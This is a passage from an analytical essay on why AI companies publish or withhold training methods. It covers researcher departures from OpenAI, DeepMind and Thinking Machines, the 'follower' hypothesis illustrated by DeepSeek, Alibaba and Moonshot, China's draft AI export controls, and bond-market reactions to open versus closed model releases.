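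This works less well for newcomers, whom nobody in the group knows yet. The ICLR study found that they still benefit from having published, but they can publish before they join. Secrecy doesn't seem to put them off either. The Information reported that young PhDs constantly queued around OpenAI's booth at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026.

### Start-ups that promise openness

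A researcher who wants to publish could join a company that promises openness, and a few senior people have. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on AlphaGo, left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI, which has pledged to release open models, according to Hoodline (2026). But they left about a year before the embargo became public, and a pledge to release models doesn't commit the company to explaining how it trained them. LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, is the most senior person to join a new company after a public disagreement about openness.

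Thinking Machines Lab is a larger test. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, recruited 20 OpenAI employees before announcing the company in February 2025, and it soon had about 60 staff. It promised to publish often, and has released several papers and blog posts about better ways to train language models. If openness were enough to keep people, the company should have competed well with OpenAI for staff.

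Instead, four of its co-founders left within a year. Tulloch eventually joined Meta. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, along with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. The Information reported that Lilian Weng was rejoining OpenAI that summer. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, quote a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff, who said the January departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". They also suggest that the company had trouble getting enough chips and that its unclear product plans frustrated some employees.

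Openness may have helped Murati hire those 60 people, but the case shows that it couldn't make up for less cash and fewer chips. OpenAI and Meta didn't have to publish their methods to hire people back from a laboratory that published its own.

The most senior group to leave Google founded a company called Discovery Loop. Jeff Dean, who had announced Google's stricter policy on papers in 2023, left in August 2026 to start it with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Dean indicated to The New York Times that leaving a public company would give him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, even when they didn't serve its financial interests, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He was asking for freedom to choose his research, and a company can offer that without letting anyone publish the results.

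Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is trying to keep researchers out of these companies. Bratton reports in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers to Not Work* that he wants academics to produce more open research because the frontier labs are publishing less. Few jobs now let researchers both publish and work on the strongest models, so his plan will appeal mainly to people who would rather publish. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight authors, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. Both companies keep their best methods private. Such a move shows that a researcher valued something else more than publishing methods, but not how much he would have given up to have both.

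### People who left over what they could publish

Some researchers have quit because of limits on publication, but the known cases at OpenAI mostly concern the effects and dangers of AI, not training methods. At least two employees reportedly left because the company had become more guarded about negative findings from its economic research. One was the data scientist Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. When Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, left in October 2024, he said it had become hard to publish on everything he considered important, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Fortune (2024) reported that another former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish about the risks of highly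 capable AI.

Employees have pressed for similar freedoms without resigning. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that in late 2026 DeepMind researchers asked to be released from confidentiality agreements so they could discuss AI's risks in public. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers who were changing OpenAI and Anthropic from within. So top researchers still have considerable power over their employers. They seem to use it more to influence how companies handle AI's risks than to win the right to publish training methods, perhaps because many of them agree that those methods should stay secret.

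Using that power can be risky. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed warned that the firings might have a chilling effect on the remaining staff, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026).

### Evidence that would settle it

Zeki's records could support a better test than its published ratios. Suppose that in the year before DeepMind introduced its embargo, 6% of its language-model researchers and 5% of its robotics researchers left, and that in the following year the figures were 14% and 8%. The estimated effect of the embargo would be

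(14 − 6) − (8 − 5) = 5 percentage points

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as low morale or the Pentagon contract, but not the higher offers that rivals made to language-model researchers. To account for those offers, Zeki could compare researchers on the language-model teams who had often published with those who rarely had. Rivals wanted both, but the frequent publishers lost much more under the embargo. Zeki would also have to allow for the waiting periods in DeepMind's contracts and check whether the frequent publishers who left went somewhere more open.

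Stern's method would measure more directly how much extra pay researchers want for giving up the right to publish, but it needs researchers who hold several offers at once, some with that right and some without. Such offers are hard to find when all the frontier labs have similar rules, and a more open lab usually also has fewer chips. Researchers could instead answer a survey like Sauermann and Roach's, with added questions about labs that also differ in computing power. If most of them asked for another $50,000 a year not to publish, any frontier lab could afford it. If the best 300 asked for $5 million each, secrecy would cost $1.5 billion a year, enough to cover the expected loss from publishing 12 methods like the one in the earlier example.

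## Whether openness now pays mainly for companies that are behind

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, have published detailed papers on how they train large language models, and they let people download the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic do neither for their best models. The three Chinese companies trail the two American ones, which suggests that openness now mainly benefits companies that are behind. Publishing helps competitors catch up, so a leader loses more by it than a follower does, and a follower may gain users, recruits and trust.

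It isn't clear how far behind the Chinese companies are. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek trailed American companies by 12 to 18 months, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) ("Highlights from Liang Wenfeng's 30,000-character financing meeting"). The gap is smaller in some fields. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite an American developer's finding that in September the newest open model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier.

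### What being behind changes

A company's rank affects the decision rule indirectly, through two of its terms. Leaders that already have an equally good method learn nothing from a follower's paper. A follower also tends to sell less, so a month's lead on a method is worth less to it.

The frontier lab in the earlier example, with sales of $2 billion a month, expected to lose $120 million and gain only $30 million by publishing its training method. Suppose a follower with sales of $1 billion a year discovers the same method. If the method adds profit worth 5% of sales, as before, a month's lead is worth about $4.2 million. Publishing would also lose the follower three months of lead, but there is only a 20% chance that rivals wouldn't have found the method soon anyway. The expected loss is therefore $2.5 million, so the follower should publish even if it gains only $10 million.

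Most of the difference comes from sales. If the same follower sold $12 billion a year, it would expect to lose $30 million by publishing and should keep the method secret. It would break even at sales of about $4 billion a year. Rank therefore matters largely because leaders tend to earn more from their models.

The hypothesis would be weaker if leaders promptly published their best methods, or if followers were as secretive as leaders. The best test would be a company that catches up, because if the hypothesis is right, the company should become more secretive as its lead becomes more valuable.

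### What the papers add to the weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see its architecture, so a developer reveals little by describing it. A paper helps rivals more when it explains the training. All the models below have open weights.

| Model | What the developer explained about training | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 14.8 trillion tokens; 2.8 million chip-hours; how to train with less precise, cheaper arithmetic | Most data sources |
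| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | How it rewarded the model for correct answers; two approaches that failed | The training data and code |
| Gemma 3 (Google), March 2025 | Up to 14 trillion tokens; distillation from a larger model | The larger model's identity and the data mixture |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba), May 2025 | 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects; the stages of training | Most data sources and the total computing power |
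| Kimi K2 (Moonshot), July 2025 | 15.5 trillion tokens; a new way of adjusting the weights; how it generated practice tasks | The training data |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI), August 2025 | 2.1 million chip-hours for the larger version; a general outline of the training | The data sources and most details of how it taught the model to reason |
| Nemotron Nano 2 (Nvidia), August 2025 | A detailed recipe, along with much of the training data | Some of the data |

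The Chinese papers contain real methods. DeepSeek's R1 paper explained how to train a model to reason by rewarding correct answers, while OpenAI was keeping its own approach secret. It also described failed experiments, which frontier labs usually leave out. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*. In their replies to the reviewers, the researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Publication thus let DeepSeek answer an accusation that could have damaged its reputation.

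But companies that are behind also compete with one another. In May 2024, DeepSeek described a way for models to keep track of long texts using less memory. Moonshot used it the following year in Kimi K2, whose design is much like DeepSeek-V3's. Publishing the method helped a direct Chinese competitor, so it probably hurt DeepSeek more than a comparison with OpenAI alone would suggest.

Alibaba has been less consistent. In September 2025 it kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed but continued to release smaller ones openly. By August 2026, Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models, along with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash.

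### Liang Wenfeng's reasons

In a 2024 interview, available in English on MR Online, Liang said secrecy gives a company only a brief advantage in a fast-changing technology. He thought DeepSeek's real protection was its team, which kept gaining know-how and building a culture of innovation. Competitors can't get either from a paper, so he thought DeepSeek lost little by publishing. He also said technical people find it rewarding when others follow their work. He called giving back "an honor" and said it attracts talent.

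DeepSeek had little need to please customers at the time. High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, paid all its costs, and DeepSeek had no plans to raise money, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. By May 2026 it had outside investors, and Liang spent nearly four hours explaining his plans to them. A transcript of the meeting leaked in July. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting") warns that DeepSeek hadn't confirmed it and that speech-recognition software may have garbled some figures. However, 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss in his closed-door meeting of 3 hours 44 minutes?"), report that a firm that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript's content.

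Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's pricing kept openness from affecting its business. Anyone can download its models and sell access to them, but DeepSeek charges only enough to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, which he put at a profit of about six times. If it sought a profit of a hundred times, a company with twenty times its costs could still undercut it. At DeepSeek's actual price, he argued, that company would lose money.

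The factor of twenty seems high for a large cloud company, especially since DeepSeek has published some of its own software for running models cheaply. Liang also said customers would use almost as much if DeepSeek doubled its price, so it could nearly double its revenue, at least until competitors undercut it. Openness costs DeepSeek little partly because it has already chosen to charge less than customers would pay. A company trying to maximize profit would lose more money by being open.

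Liang explained that restraint by saying the AI industry would become so large that anyone who tried to keep all the profits would fail, and that taking less made DeepSeek more likely to build artificial general intelligence. He also thought openness gave staff a sense of achievement and held the company together, according to 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) ("Contents of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting revealed"). Keeping the team stable was the one thing he wouldn't compromise on. His view of how openness affects staff resembles LeCun's hiring argument. But Liang added that the recent funding had greatly reduced the risk of people leaving, so money evidently matters at DeepSeek too.

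Liang promised to open DeepSeek's strongest model rather than keep it inside the company and release a weaker one. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has gone that far. He also told investors that profit isn't the goal, which is unlikely to impress them and so makes his belief in openness more credible. But Liang doubted that competitors could make much use of DeepSeek's work, since small companies lack the resources for frontier research and large ones are badly organized for it. He would find it harder to keep believing in openness if he thought rivals could easily take DeepSeek's customers.

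Liang applied something like the follower hypothesis to a competitor, saying that Zhipu's openness felt forced, whereas DeepSeek had intended to be open from the start.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The proposal would ban exports of some, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports. Companies would need a license to export others.

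The controls would not cover technology already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* ("The commerce ministry explains the revision of China's catalog of prohibited and restricted technology exports") that a company wanting to open-source a restricted technology would automatically get a license almost as soon as it applied. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or website without the developer needing a license.

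In its explanation, the ministry promises automatic licenses for open-sourcing but mentions papers only as a way technology may already have become public. It is therefore unclear whether a company would need permission before publishing a restricted training method for the first time in a paper.

Starting the day of the announcement, the ministries also required companies to register exports of the listed technologies. Within a week DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered for open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) ("DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration to take AI models abroad"). MiniMax's registration covered some models it hadn't yet released, so the government can encourage openness while learning about some releases in advance.

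The Chinese government may not always encourage openness. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If Chinese companies catch up and then close their models, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether they did so to protect their sales or to obey the government.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China describe openness as a Chinese state strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the committees report that state funds and subsidized computing power help developers bear heavy losses. The committees' Republican chairmen want a national effort to build American alternatives, so they have reason to stress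 the Chinese government's role. But subsidies make it easier for a developer to give a model away, whatever its motives.

### Who uses Chinese models in America

The committees spent seven months examining how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its models, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

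*Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the committees chose these companies as illustrations, so their experience doesn't show how common such use is. The committees found that customers chose the models for their low cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customization. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies in which open models were 70–90% cheaper to use than equally capable closed ones.

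Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba sells cloud computing that customers can use to run its models, but it doesn't earn cloud revenue from Airbnb, which uses a provider in the United States. Having many users therefore benefits a company that is behind only if it can charge some of them later or gain in other ways, such as reputation. Some Chinese developers have begun trying to charge users. The committees report that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

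Alibaba probably gave up little revenue from Airbnb by releasing the weights. An American company may be unwilling to send customers' messages to a Chinese company's servers, but it can run an open model on its own servers. The committees acknowledge that this greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Open weights are therefore especially useful to a developer that foreign customers don't trust. A Chinese company would have this reason to release weights even if it had the best model.

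These customers need the weights but not the training method, so their demand does little to explain why DeepSeek also publishes papers that Moonshot's engineers can use.

### How bond markets reacted

Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, tested whether financial markets respond differently to open and closed models. He took 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, of which 23 were open, and followed the yields (interest rates) on US government bonds for 15 trading days before and after each. Because many of these periods overlapped, he estimated the effects together. In simplified form, the change in yield on day t is

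Δyₜ = open-release effects + closed-release effects + μ + εₜ

Each effect is the average daily change at a given number of days before or after a release, μ is the usual daily trend, and εₜ is everything else. Adding up the daily effects gives the total change around a release.

Fifteen days after a closed release, yields on 30-year bonds had fallen 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to trend, while after an open release they had risen 0.11 to 0.15 points. The rise was only borderline significant, but the difference between the two kinds of release was clear. None of three factors consistently explained that difference: the models' performance, their distance from the best model of the day and, among open models, whether the developer was Chinese.

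This is mild evidence that openness matters economically in itself and isn't merely a sign that a developer is behind. But bond yields don't measure whether the developer gained by releasing its weights. Björkegren also looked at the share prices of large American technology companies, but the results were too noisy to support a conclusion. His method assumes that developers don't time their releases around other events that move interest rates, and 47 releases is a small sample. He suggests several explanations, including that open models lead more kinds of companies to borrow and invest.

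### Open weights from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia

OpenAI and Google are leaders, yet they released gpt-oss and the Gemma family with open weights. Both kept their strongest models closed, so these releases fit the decision rule if we apply it to each model rather than to each company. Customers who need the best model still have to pay for it, and those happy with a weaker one might otherwise have downloaded Qwen.

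OpenAI and Google also disclosed less about their most valuable methods than DeepSeek did. OpenAI wrote that it had trained gpt-oss to reason using techniques similar to those behind its paid model o3, but didn't explain them in enough detail for others to repeat. Google reported how much text it used to train Gemma 3, described a design that saves memory, and said it had used a larger model to train Gemma, but not which one. A rival could learn something about efficiency from either company's report, but not how to train GPT-5 or Gemini.

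Nvidia disclosed the most of the three, including 6.6 trillion tokens of training data with Nemotron Nano 2. The follower hypothesis fits, since Nvidia's models trail the best, but its chip business is a better explanation, as it was for the Megatron code. If a published recipe persuaded 20 companies to train their own models, and each spent $5 million on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would sell $100 million of chips even if all 20 models were better than its own.

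### Followers that stay closed

Many companies that were behind have still kept their models closed. Amazon did so with its Nova models in 2024. ByteDance did the same in 2025 with the main models behind Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, and Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in 2026. All three had customers they could charge or large services of their own to protect. No company that clearly leads in language models promptly publishes its best training methods. Companies therefore seem to open their best work only when they are behind, but being behind isn't enough to make them do so.

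Whether a company is ahead or behind explains the leaders' secrecy better than the followers' openness. Among followers, the money at stake seems to matter more than how far behind they are. Chinese companies have another reason to be open, because foreign customers don't trust their servers, and government support makes openness cheaper for them. Developers' beliefs probably matter too. Linåker and colleagues interviewed developers from 14 open language-model projects, some of whom wanted to promote open science or improve support for neglected languages. People may give flattering accounts of their own motives, but if DeepSeek had only wanted users, it could have released its models' weights without explaining how it trained them.

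DeepSeek may eventually provide the missing test of the hypothesis. Liang hopes to cut the American lead to six months or even three, and he told investors that $1 billion a year in revenue would cover all of DeepSeek's costs. The follower in the example should still publish at that level of revenue but stop above about $4 billion a year. If DeepSeek's revenue passed that point, Liang would have to give up profit to keep his promise.
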